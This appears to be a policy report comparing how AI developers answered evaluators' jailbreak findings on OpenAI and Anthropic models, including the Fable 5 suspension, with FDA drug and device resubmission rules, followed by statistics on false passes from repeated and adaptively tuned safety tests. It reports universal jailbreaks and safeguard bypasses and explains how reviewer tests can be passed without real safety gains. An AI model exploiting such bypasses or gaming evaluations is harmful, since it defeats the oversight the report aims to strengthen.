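AISI's later tests of OpenAI's cyber safeguards had less encouraging results. For GPT-5.5, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration error, so AISI couldn't verify the final setup. The system card reports no later check by AISI. OpenAI says the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified from other outside testers, but those were all attacks OpenAI already knew about.

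According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers again had inside information, so an ordinary attacker would probably have needed longer. The model appeared to keep its full hacking ability when jailbroken. By the July launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

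The same system card reports that OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards on, the best one it found let the model complete 10% of the tasks in a set of hacking exercises. After OpenAI added protections, the model completed none with the same attack. Given AISI's results, the drop to zero shows only that this attack stopped working, though on its own it would look like a complete fix.

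Four private testing organisations also had access to GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June. The limited preview that the government requested began on 26 June, so OpenAI was probably still changing the safeguards while the full launch was on hold. The system card doesn't say whether officials asked for any of those changes.

OpenAI now reruns old jailbreaks on each new model to check that retraining hasn't undone earlier fixes. OpenAI reported that Astra, a successor to GPT-5.6, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. New attacks from AISI would be a harder test than rerunning old ones.

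### Claude Fable 5

The objection with the largest consequences came after release. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few organisations for defending computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, but Fable has much stricter safeguards.

Before the launch, Anthropic told the government several times that Fable was coming, and the government didn't object, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

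On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of the next day conflict. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that White House officials described export controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it ninety minutes to take both models down, but no details of the threat. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. So a quick fix might have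 been enough, but if Anthropic's source is right, the company didn't know exactly what to fix when the deadline began.

The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had to infer the concern from conversations with officials and a report it believed was the basis of the order.

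#### The argument about weaker models

Anthropic first answered on 12 June that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. It also discussed the attack code, which the first statement hadn't mentioned, and said that every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

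Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. Fortune (2026) reported that officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

The two sides may have been arguing about different risks. Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. Officials may have worried more about what else the technique could get the model to do. One told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. If so, showing that a weaker model could match Fable on an easy task wouldn't reassure them. They would want to know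 whether the technique also worked on the hardest attacks, where the underlying model can do things that weaker ones can't. Anthropic says the technique was narrow and exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test on such attacks.

#### The new classifier

Although Anthropic thought the finding was minor, it worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

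The figure covers one technique, and Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it made, how much it varied them, or how the classifier did against related techniques. The risk also depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A real attacker might have a lower chance of success, because Anthropic monitors for misuse and could notice the failed attempts.

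The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It considers the behaviour in Amazon's report part of this safety margin, closer to routine defensive work than to an attack. But it published no false-alarm rates from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how many more harmless requests are now flagged.

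If Anthropic was right about Amazon's report, the new classifier mostly blocks useful work and adds little safety. If officials were right, they needed evidence about related techniques as well as this one. The classifier was a material change, but the published evidence doesn't show it was a genuine fix.

CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but gives no scores or methods. That praise covers both versions, so it supports Anthropic's claim that Fable was well protected all along but doesn't show whether the new classifier made Fable safer.

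#### The reversal

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a selected group of American organisations, relying on limits on who could use the model. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns. Fable returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

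Anthropic also made promises largely unrelated to Amazon's technique. It offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The government may have changed its mind because of the classifier, CAISI's tests, these promises, or Anthropic's argument that the finding was minor.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) complains that the administration neither explained its decision to lift the restrictions nor said what had changed to make the model safe. The complaint is fair, because Anthropic described its new classifier but only the government could say whether that was why it lifted the restrictions. A developer facing a similar order still can't tell from this case what kind of answer would get it lifted. Sexton also says that the officials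 Amazon alerted hadn't taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposed criteria are:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others could obtain it

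The first criterion would give a low score to anything that weaker models can already do, which was Anthropic's argument in June. This consideration is sensible, and Amazon's involvement makes the scale less likely to be one-sided. But Anthropic proposed the consideration while defending its own model, so other reviewers should examine it before adopting it. The second criterion is closer to what officials may have feared. To score it properly, someone would have to try a reported technique on tasks that aren't in the report.

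### Eight cases from two developers

The evaluator that raised the objection often didn't test the final version, and the public usually relies on the developer for the result.

| Case | Retest by whoever objected | Main account of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, Apollo | None reported | Anthropic |
| gpt-oss, METR | Read the revised paper | METR, with OpenAI's approval |
| ChatGPT Agent, CAISI | None reported | OpenAI |
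| Biological safeguards, AISI | Repeated rounds | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's classifiers, CAISI and AISI | Several versions | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, AISI | Couldn't verify the final version | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, AISI | Repeated rounds; no result reported for the last fixes | OpenAI |
| Fable 5, US government | CAISI tested old and new safeguards | Anthropic |

Developers can respond quickly to a reported attack. OpenAI needed one business day for ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic had its new classifier ready within three weeks. There is much less evidence that a change also works against unreported attacks. The best evidence comes from AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, where new jailbreaks became harder to find. AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 is evidence to the contrary. The two results concern different dangers and models, so they don't show that OpenAI's fixes got worse.

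Eight cases are too few to estimate how often developers' fixes are genuine, and they aren't a random sample. Developers mostly decide which reviews the public hears about, and they have more reason to describe a flaw they repaired than an objection they persuaded reviewers to drop. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies represented, which may just mean that the others published less.

None of the eight developers' responses came after a formal rejection that had published rules for resubmitting. The order against Fable 5 came closest to a rejection because it alone had legal force, but the government never published what Anthropic had to do to get it lifted.

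## How drug and device regulators sort second applications

Drug companies have published rules for reapplying after a rejection, which the AI developers in those eight cases lacked. The FDA, which decides whether a new drug can be sold in the United States, has sorted second applications into two classes since the late 1990s. In one case in its files, a drug was approved on the third attempt, and it is hard to tell why.

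### The complete response letter

If the FDA won't approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter. The agency adopted this letter in *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (Federal Register, 2008), replacing two older letters that had called a drug "approvable" or "not approvable". With the new letter, the agency no longer indicates whether it expects to approve the drug later.

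Under the current regulations, set out in eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the letter must describe every specific deficiency the FDA has identified. When possible, the FDA also recommends how the company could address each one. If the data are plainly inadequate, the agency can send the letter before inspecting factories or reviewing the label, so more objections may follow. Reviewers are supposed to point out easily corrected problems during the review, which leaves the letter mainly for major scientific issues.

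The company then has three options. It can resubmit the application with an answer to every deficiency, withdraw it and perhaps apply again later, or ask for a hearing on whether the FDA has grounds to refuse. After a hearing request, the FDA has sixty days to approve the drug or formally refuse and offer a hearing. For vaccines, cell therapies and other biological products, the parallel rule reproduced by FindLaw lists only resubmission and withdrawal. The company can also meet the reviewers to discuss what approval would take, or dispute their decision with more senior officials. If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn, but the agency grants any reasonable request for more time.

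The FDA first checks whether a drug company's resubmission is complete. Reviewers compare it with the agency's rejection letter, and if it leaves any deficiency unaddressed, the FDA tells the company and doesn't start the review clock. By contrast, OpenAI could decline some of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss and still release the models.

### Class 1 and Class 2

Once a response is complete, its contents determine how long the review takes. The FDA's *Classifying Resubmissions of Original NDAs, BLAs, and Efficacy Supplements* (2024), a manual for its drug reviewers, defines the two classes of resubmission.

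| Class | What the company sends | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only minor items, such as draft or final labelling, routine safety updates, shelf-life data, test results on the last one or two batches, plans for studies after approval, a minor re-analysis of old data, or small clarifications | 2 months |
| 2 | Anything not on the Class 1 list, including anything that needs an advisory committee, a new factory inspection or new restrictions on how patients get the drug | 6 months |

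A resubmission gets the six-month Class 2 review unless every item in it is on the Class 1 list, so a company can't get a new trial reviewed faster by submitting it with label edits. The FDA also decides whether a re-analysis or clarification is minor. A safety update counts as Class 1 only if it doesn't contain large amounts of new information, such as important side effects the company hadn't reported before.

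The FDA looks more closely at a resubmission when the company has changed more. This is sensible, because a corrected label gives reviewers little to reconsider, while a new trial may affect their whole judgement of the drug. But the class reflects only how much reviewers have to examine. A large Class 2 resubmission can still fail to answer the FDA's objection, and a completeness check shows only that the company has offered an answer to each point.

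### What happened to 302 new drugs

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) traces 302 drugs with new active ingredients that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. It excludes biological products, generic drugs, diagnostic agents and applications that companies withdrew before a decision. The FDA approved half of the 302 drugs when companies first submitted them.

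| Outcome by June 2013 | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Approved at the first review | 151 |
| Approved at the second review | 55 |
| Approved at the third review | 13 |
| Approved later still | 3 |
| Resubmitted but not approved | 16 |
| Not resubmitted for the same use | 64 |

In all, 222 drugs (73.5%) reached the market. For the 71 that needed more than one attempt, the delay after the first rejection ranged from 47 days to six and a half years, with a median of 435 days.

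The FDA eventually approved 71 (82%) of the 87 drugs that companies resubmitted. The rate would probably have been lower if companies had resubmitted every rejected drug, because the 64 they dropped presumably included many that they had no way to rescue. The figure also doesn't show how often the FDA approved a drug because its maker had fixed a real problem, and how often because the agency had come to see the drug differently.

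Sacks and colleagues read the FDA's letters and internal reviews to find out why the first attempts failed. Some drugs didn't work or weren't safe, but for many others the data were too poor to tell. In 24 of the 151 failures, the company hadn't established the right dose. In 20, it had measured something that didn't reflect a meaningful benefit to patients, such as a change in a laboratory value of unknown importance. In another 20, different measures of benefit gave inconsistent results, and in 17 the drug seemed to work in some trials, hospitals or groups of patients but not in others. A further 20 drugs did better than a placebo but looked worse than existing treatment.

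Doubts about whether a drug worked were much harder to overcome than doubts about its safety. Of the 39 drugs that failed on safety alone, 61.5% eventually got approval, compared with 31.3% of the 48 that failed on effectiveness alone. Sacks and colleagues suggest that a company can sometimes deal with a safety problem through labelling and risk-management programmes, for example by warning patients with weak hearts not to take the drug. A new label can't make an ineffective drug work. However, in trials of 11 of the rejected drugs, more patients died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and the FDA approved none of the 11 during the study period.

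The classification depends on the judgement of FDA reviewers, who were assessing their own agency's reasons. The counts of approvals and delays don't depend on that judgement and are the most reliable part of the study.

### Flibanserin

Flibanserin is a daily pill for women with distressingly low sexual desire. The FDA rejected it in 2010 and 2013 and approved it in August 2015. Between the 2013 and 2015 decisions, the company supplied new studies while a public campaign accused the agency of sexism, so the case is a good test of whether an outsider can separate the effect of the evidence from that of the pressure.

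#### Two rejections

The German company Boehringer Ingelheim first developed flibanserin as an antidepressant. It didn't work as one, but a trial suggested an effect on sexual function, and in October 2009 the company applied to sell it for low desire in premenopausal women. Outside advisers voted 10 to 1 that the company hadn't shown the drug worked, and 11 to 0 against its balance of benefit and risk, according to the FDA's assessment of the drug's risks, *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Review* (Dunn, Blair and colleagues, 2015).

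The FDA has published both rejection letters, along with Chang's *Clinical Memorandum* (2015), a later correction to the second. In the first letter, from August 2010, the agency explained that the company had named two main measures of success for its trials. In two trials, women on flibanserin reported more satisfying sexual events than women on placebo, but their desire, recorded daily in an electronic diary, didn't improve significantly. Results from a questionnaire about desire over the previous four weeks favoured the drug, but the FDA refused to substitute them for the diary, which the company had chosen in advance. It asked for another trial, and for studies of alcohol, other medicines, accidental injury and abuse.

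Boehringer sold the drug to a small American company, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, which resubmitted it in March 2013 with 14 more studies. The most important was a new placebo-controlled trial that made the four-week questionnaire one of its main measures. Naming the questionnaire before a trial on new patients gave the drug a real chance to fail, whereas swapping measures on the old data would have been repackaging, because it would have changed only which result the company put first. The drug passed, although the FDA had never formally agreed to the questionnaire. The agency also noted that only 10 of 15 women in one small study and 16 of 30 in another thought the questionnaire's two questions covered all their problems with desire.

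In September 2013 the FDA accepted that flibanserin had consistently shown "modest improvements". The share of women who responded was about ten percentage points higher on the drug than on placebo, and the typical gain was between half and one extra satisfying sexual event a month. But the agency wasn't convinced that this outweighed the risks, which included fainting, low blood pressure and sleepiness. In a study of flibanserin with alcohol, two of the 25 volunteers had needed medical help, and all but two of the volunteers were men. The FDA asked for a study of driving the morning after a dose and for ways to keep patients from combining the pill with alcohol or certain medicines. It also recommended looking for a group of women who might benefit more.

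The FDA supported its concern about injuries in that letter with two incorrect figures, writing that sedation accompanied 74% of reported injuries in women taking flibanserin and 37% in women taking placebo. The company raised the issue, the agency re-analysed the data, and a month after approval Chang corrected the figures to 21% and 6%. The correction didn't remove the objection, since sedation was still more common with the drug, but the error suggests that reviewers' figures need checking as well as applicants'.

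#### The campaign

In December 2013 Sprout formally disputed the rejection. According to CBS News, the company argued that the FDA should approve the drug without more data. The agency rejected the appeal in February 2014. Between those dates, ten leaders of women's groups met senior FDA officials to complain that men had more treatments for sexual problems than women. The ISSWSH (2016), a medical society for women's sexual health that supported the drug, says officials acknowledged "an unconscious gender bias" at the meeting.

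A campaign called Even the Score then took up the complaint. CBS News reported that Sprout helped fund the campaign. Its spokeswoman declined to tell Medical Xpress (2015) how much of its money came from companies. Sprout's chief executive, Cindy Whitehead, told BuzzFeed News (*How Big Pharma Used Feminism To Get The “Female Viagra” Approved*) that the company had nothing to do with the group's original formation. Critics of the FDA claimed it had approved more than twenty drugs for men's sexual problems, but the agency counted five, according to BioPharma Dive.

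#### What changed before approval

Sprout resubmitted in February 2015. In June a new panel of advisers voted 18 to 6 for approval, on condition that the FDA do more about the risks than list them on the label. Sprout argued against mandatory restrictions, and later asked the FDA to drop the formal warning against any use with alcohol and a form for patients to sign. The agency kept the alcohol warning and required prescribers and pharmacies to be certified. Comparing the 2013 letter with the position at approval shows which objections had new answers.

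| Objection in 2013 | Position at approval in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Drivers may be impaired the next morning | New study found no impairment at the normal dose or double it |
| Other medicines may raise the drug's level in the body | New study of the enzymes involved, plus warnings |
| Alcohol may cause fainting, and the study was mostly of men | Warning, training for prescribers and pharmacists, and a study in women to follow after approval |
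| Benefit is modest | No new trial of benefit |
| Questionnaire may not capture desire properly | More work on validating it |

The driving study is the clearest new evidence. The FDA had asked for it before the campaign existed, and an unfavourable result could have prevented approval. The restrictions changed the conditions of use, much as access controls do for an AI model. However, the FDA accepted a promise to provide evidence on alcohol later, and the drug's benefit, which the agency had found too small in 2013, was the same size in 2015.

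At least three FDA reviewers still recommended rejecting flibanserin (Addyi), BioSpace's *Sprout’s Female Libido Drug Brings Up More FDA Dissent and Men-Oriented Testing* reported. FDAnews' *Addyi Sexual Desire Drug Received Dissent From Reviewers Before Approval* described their concern that the marginal benefit didn't outweigh the risks. Hylton Joffe, who directed the responsible division, cited the lack of any similar drug for women as a reason to approve it. In December 2015 he and colleagues took the unusual step of explaining the decision in a medical journal. MDedge's *FDA sheds light on flibanserin approval* quoted them as writing "in the face of divergent views" to clarify why the agency had approved a drug it had twice rejected. According to BioPharma Dive's summary of their account, the FDA would have rejected the drug again without the completed studies and the restrictions.

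This explanation is plausible, but the campaign may still have mattered. Whether a small benefit justifies a given risk is a matter of judgement, and the campaign also made the argument about unmet need. On the other hand, the FDA had rejected Sprout's dispute only weeks after the meeting with women's groups, so pressure alone didn't work. Pressure has moved the agency before. It cleared a knee implant called Menaflex after members of Congress intervened, and later called the clearance a mistake. It hasn't called flibanserin's approval a mistake. Urology Times (2025) reported that the agency extended the approval to postmenopausal women in December 2025.

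### RP1 and the reversals of 2026

A more recent case involved less new evidence. Replimune wants to sell RP1, a modified virus that doctors inject into melanomas, for use alongside an approved immunotherapy. The FDA rejected RP1 in July 2025. According to CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Second CRL for RP1 Nivolumab in Advanced Melanoma* (2026), the agency had no safety objections but considered the trial inadequate to show that RP1 worked, partly because the patients differed so much from one another.

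Replimune resubmitted in October with new analyses of how RP1 works and how patients had fared on earlier treatment, according to BioSpace's *Replimune’s advanced melanoma drug rebuffed by FDA for second time*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rejects melanoma drug, again* reported that the FDA also looked at early results from a larger trial, but these covered only 40 of the 400 planned patients, 22 on RP1 and 18 in the comparison group. The agency assigned different reviewers to "maintain objectivity and account for potential bias", and on 10 April 2026 they reached the same conclusion as the first team.

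The FDA treated Replimune's resubmission as Class 2 and allowed the full six months for review. Capricor's response to the rejection of its muscular dystrophy treatment was also Class 2, but according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA reconsidering Capricor’s snubbed DMD cell therapy after 'lifting' rejection*, it included headline results from a phase 3 trial, a large trial that companies usually run last. Nobody could tell from the class alone which company had the better answer. The fresh review team was a useful safeguard in Replimune's case, because its agreement with the first team makes it less likely that one group's prejudice caused the first rejection.

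Within weeks of the second rejection, the FDA's commissioner and the head of its biologics centre had both left, and Replimune filed a third time. BioSpace's *Replimune gives cancer immunotherapy a third try after FDA leadership shakeup* found it unclear what specific changes had allowed this. BioCentury's *FDA reviving drugs derailed under Makary and Prasad* (2026) counted at least seven therapies that the agency had approved, revived or reopened since March after major setbacks under the old leadership. Some may have deserved another look, and because these drugs were selected for their reversals, they can't give a success rate like the one in Sacks and colleagues' study. But if a decision changes when the officials change, the developer's new data may have had little to do with it.

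Reviewers can also object to evidence they previously accepted. Pierre Fabre received a letter in January 2025 about manufacturing faults in tabelecleucel, a cell therapy for a rare complication of transplants. A year later, the company reported that the FDA considered the faults resolved but now objected to the main trial, which it had previously accepted (*FDA Issues New CRL for Pierre Fabre’s Tabelecleucel BLA, Requests Additional Study*, American Pharmaceutical Review, 2026). Fixing the faults that reviewers identify doesn't guarantee approval, though a developer could fairly complain if it learns of the remaining objection a year late.

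Some companies reapply after more than one rejection. One of the 14 rejection letters that the FDA published in July 2026 was the third refusal of a cancer drug combination, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*.

### Devices that change after clearance

Medical devices are closer to AI models than drugs are, because manufacturers often alter devices after they go on sale. Most devices of moderate risk reach the American market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally. This means it has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. If the FDA disagrees, the manufacturer can submit a new 510(k) with better data or use a more demanding route.

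Federal regulations require a new 510(k) for a change to a cleared device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. Because the rule covers changes that "could" have such an effect, a manufacturer can't avoid review by showing afterwards that the change did no harm. The FDA's 2017 guidance also applies the rule to changes meant to make a device significantly safer. Such a change can have side effects, and reviewers can't assume it works just because the manufacturer intended it to.

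Under the guidance, manufacturers compare the altered device with the version the FDA last cleared, not the version they last sold. Otherwise a company could make ten changes, each trivial on its own, and end up with a very different device that the FDA had never reviewed. The same could happen with an AI model that a developer retrains a little every week. The weak point is that manufacturers decide for themselves whether a change needs a new 510(k). They must document their reasons, but the FDA may not see them unless it inspects the company.

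Software that improves by retraining would be slow to update if every important change required a new submission. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer includes in its original submission. According to the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalized in December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

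Suppose a hospital program warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms, and promises to release an update only if the program still catches at least 90% of real emergencies in test data kept out of training. The manufacturer can release a version that catches 93% with fewer false alarms, but the plan doesn't permit one that catches 88%, even if it also gives fewer false alarms. To claim that the program now predicts emergencies an hour ahead, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the FDA never agreed to that claim.

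An AI developer could use a plan like this for routine updates. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards several times after AISI began testing, and AISI couldn't verify the final version. With an agreed plan, both would have known beforehand which updates needed another review and which tests the rest had to pass. But the hospital program does one job, and its manufacturer can measure how well. A general-purpose model does thousands, and training that improves one can damage another. A plan would work better for a narrow component, such as a classifier that blocks requests about weapons, than for the whole model. A plan also can't cover a developer's response to an objection that nobody foresaw.

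### A molecule stays the same

The comparison with drugs fails because a drug stays the same between applications, while an AI model may not. FDA rules require companies to standardise the identity, strength, quality and purity of a drug they test, so that the results apply to the drug they sell. Flibanserin was the same molecule in 2015 as in 2009, and each resubmission added evidence about it. By 2013 more than 7,000 women had taken at least one dose, and the FDA could ask Sprout to combine its new and old safety data in the same tables.

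A developer that retrains its model can't add up results in this way. If a model passes 1,000 tests, and its developer then retrains it and runs 100 more, only the last 100 directly test the model under review. The earlier results are still relevant if the two versions behave alike, but the developer has to show that they do. A small change to training can also have a large effect. According to Anthropic, accidentally leaving one dataset out of training contributed to the problems with the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Sorting resubmissions by how much the developer has changed would therefore be riskier for AI than for drugs, where a few changes to the paperwork don't alter the tablet.

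AI developers also work much faster than drug companies. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 within three weeks, while the drugs in Sacks and colleagues' study took a median of 435 days to get from rejection to approval. Speed helps when a safeguard needs fixing, but it also lets a developer make several versions in a week and submit the one that looks best. A drug company has to pay for another study and wait months for the result, which discourages it from trying one variation after another until the FDA approves one.

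An AI developer can also train a rejected model to pass the reviewer's test without making it safer anywhere else, and may do so without realising it. Sprout could choose which flibanserin studies to run and how to present them, but it couldn't alter the drug so that patients did well in a driving test and were still drowsy on the road.

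## Why passing on a later attempt proves less

An AI developer can return with a new version within days, so a reviewer may see many attempts at the same test. Every attempt gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck. The developer also learns something about the test from each objection, which can help it raise the score without making the model safer.

### Luck

Suppose a developer resubmits an unsafe model without changing it. Language models don't answer the same way every time, and testers can only try a sample of the requests a model might get. An unsafe model will therefore sometimes produce a false pass, meaning that it passes a test it ought to fail. If the chance of this on one attempt is p, the chance of failing k independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, which leaves

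P(at least one false pass) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the chance p of passing each attempt is 5%, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Over ten attempts it is about 40%, and by the fourteenth the developer is more likely than not to have passed at least once.

Attempts at the same test usually aren't independent, which lowers these figures. If a model always gives the same answers to the same items, all five attempts have the same result and the chance of passing stays at 5%. Or suppose one unsafe model in ten passes half the time, because it has a weakness the test mostly misses, and the other nine never pass. The average pass rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 9.7%. Whatever the correlation between attempts, this chance can't exceed 25%, the sum of the five separate chances.

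When a reviewer asks for a second pass as extra proof of safety, correlation between the tests makes that pass weaker evidence. An unsafe model would pass two independent tests only 0.25% of the time, but in the example with one weak spot in ten, it would pass both 2.5% of the time, ten times as often.

### Remembering the failures

A pass means much less if the reviewer knows that the same model failed earlier. Say a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model is unsafe. The test is a good one, which 90% of safe models pass and only 5% of unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is unsafe after passing first time is

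0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 2.3%

If the model failed once and then passed, with nothing changed in between, the reviewer has to include the failure as well:

0.3 × 0.95 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 18.4%

That is eight times as high, even though the model's latest result is the same. Each pass divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 18, and each failure multiplies them by 9.5. A failure followed by a pass therefore multiplies the odds by 9.5/18, or about 0.53, whatever odds the reviewer started with.

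| Record of an unchanged model | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Pass | 2.3% |
| Fail, pass | 18.4% |
| Fail, fail, pass | 68.2% |
| Fail, pass, pass | 1.2% |

Extra attempts do no harm if they are independent and the reviewer counts them all. A model with one failure and two passes is even slightly more likely to be safe than one that passed its only test. But extra attempts mislead a reviewer who sees only the passes. If a developer could make up to five attempts in private and show only a success, the chance that the model is unsafe is 8.8%, but a reviewer who took the success for a first attempt would put it at 2.3%.

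A repair makes the old failure less relevant, because the model that failed was a different one. After one failure, the reviewer in this example should think the model 80% likely to be unsafe. Suppose the developer's repair has an even chance of making an unsafe model safe. If the repaired model passes, there is a 3.6% chance that it is unsafe, which is close to the figure for a first-time pass. But the reviewer needs some reason to think the repair could have worked, and without one the figure is 18.4%.

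### The price of extra attempts

A reviewer can allow several attempts and still keep the total chance of a false pass at 5% by making each attempt harder to pass. For five attempts, the simplest method is to allow each one a 1% chance of a false pass. If the attempts are independent, the exact figure is 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or 1.02%, but 1% also works when the attempts are correlated.

Making each attempt harder to pass by luck requires a longer test. Suppose a developer has to show that its model fails less than 1% of the time, and the reviewer requires a run of trials with no failures. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time passes n trials in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. Getting that probability below 5% takes 299 trials, and getting it below 1% takes 459, which is 54% more for every attempt.

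Requiring more trials also makes good models more likely to fail a given attempt. A model that fails once in a thousand trials on average has a 74% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, but only a 63% chance of getting through 459. If it gets five attempts, with new trials each time, its chance of passing at least once is still over 99%, so its developer mostly loses time.

The reviewer can also divide the 5% unequally, allowing 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous share for each later one. The total never exceeds 5%, however many times the developer resubmits. The first attempt requires 368 clean trials, the second 437, and each later one about 69 more than the one before.

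### When objections reveal the test

These rules work as long as the developer can't tailor its next version to the test items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the usual bound for k models that a developer chose before seeing any results. On a test of n randomly drawn items, the chance that any model's measured score is off by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 5.1 for five and 6.4 for a hundred. Testing many models widens the margin only modestly if the developer fixed the list in advance.

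A developer that has read an objection uses the last result to design the next version, which statisticians call adaptive data analysis. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the usual theory assumes the analyst chose every test before seeing the data. The textbook remedy is to collect new data for each attempt, so m attempts need about m times as much. Five fresh tests of 459 items would need 2,295 items, which is a lot if experts have to write each one.

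Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how badly reusing test data can mislead. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 attributes each, all random noise, and gave each record one of two labels at random, with equal probability. No method could therefore predict the labels of new records with better than 50% accuracy. They used half the records for training and withheld the other half for checking. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the withheld half and about 50% on new data.

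Nobody in this experiment cheated, and checking each attribute against withheld data looks like good practice. A developer does much the same thing when it keeps every small change that improves the reviewer's score and drops the rest.

#### Saying less

One remedy is to reveal less about the withheld data. In a method called Thresholdout, the analyst submits a result from the training data. If it is close to the result on the withheld data, the analyst is told only that the two agree. If not, the analyst gets the withheld result with random noise added, and uses up part of a fixed budget. In the noise experiment, this prevented the false 63% result. When the researchers planted 20 attributes that really predicted the label, the analyst could still find them.

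A related method, SparseValidate, gives yes-or-no answers and limits how many can report a failure. The proof relies on counting the developer's possible next submissions. If the feedback so far could have taken only N forms, it could have led to at most N submissions. The reviewer can allow for all of them, as if the developer had listed them beforehand.

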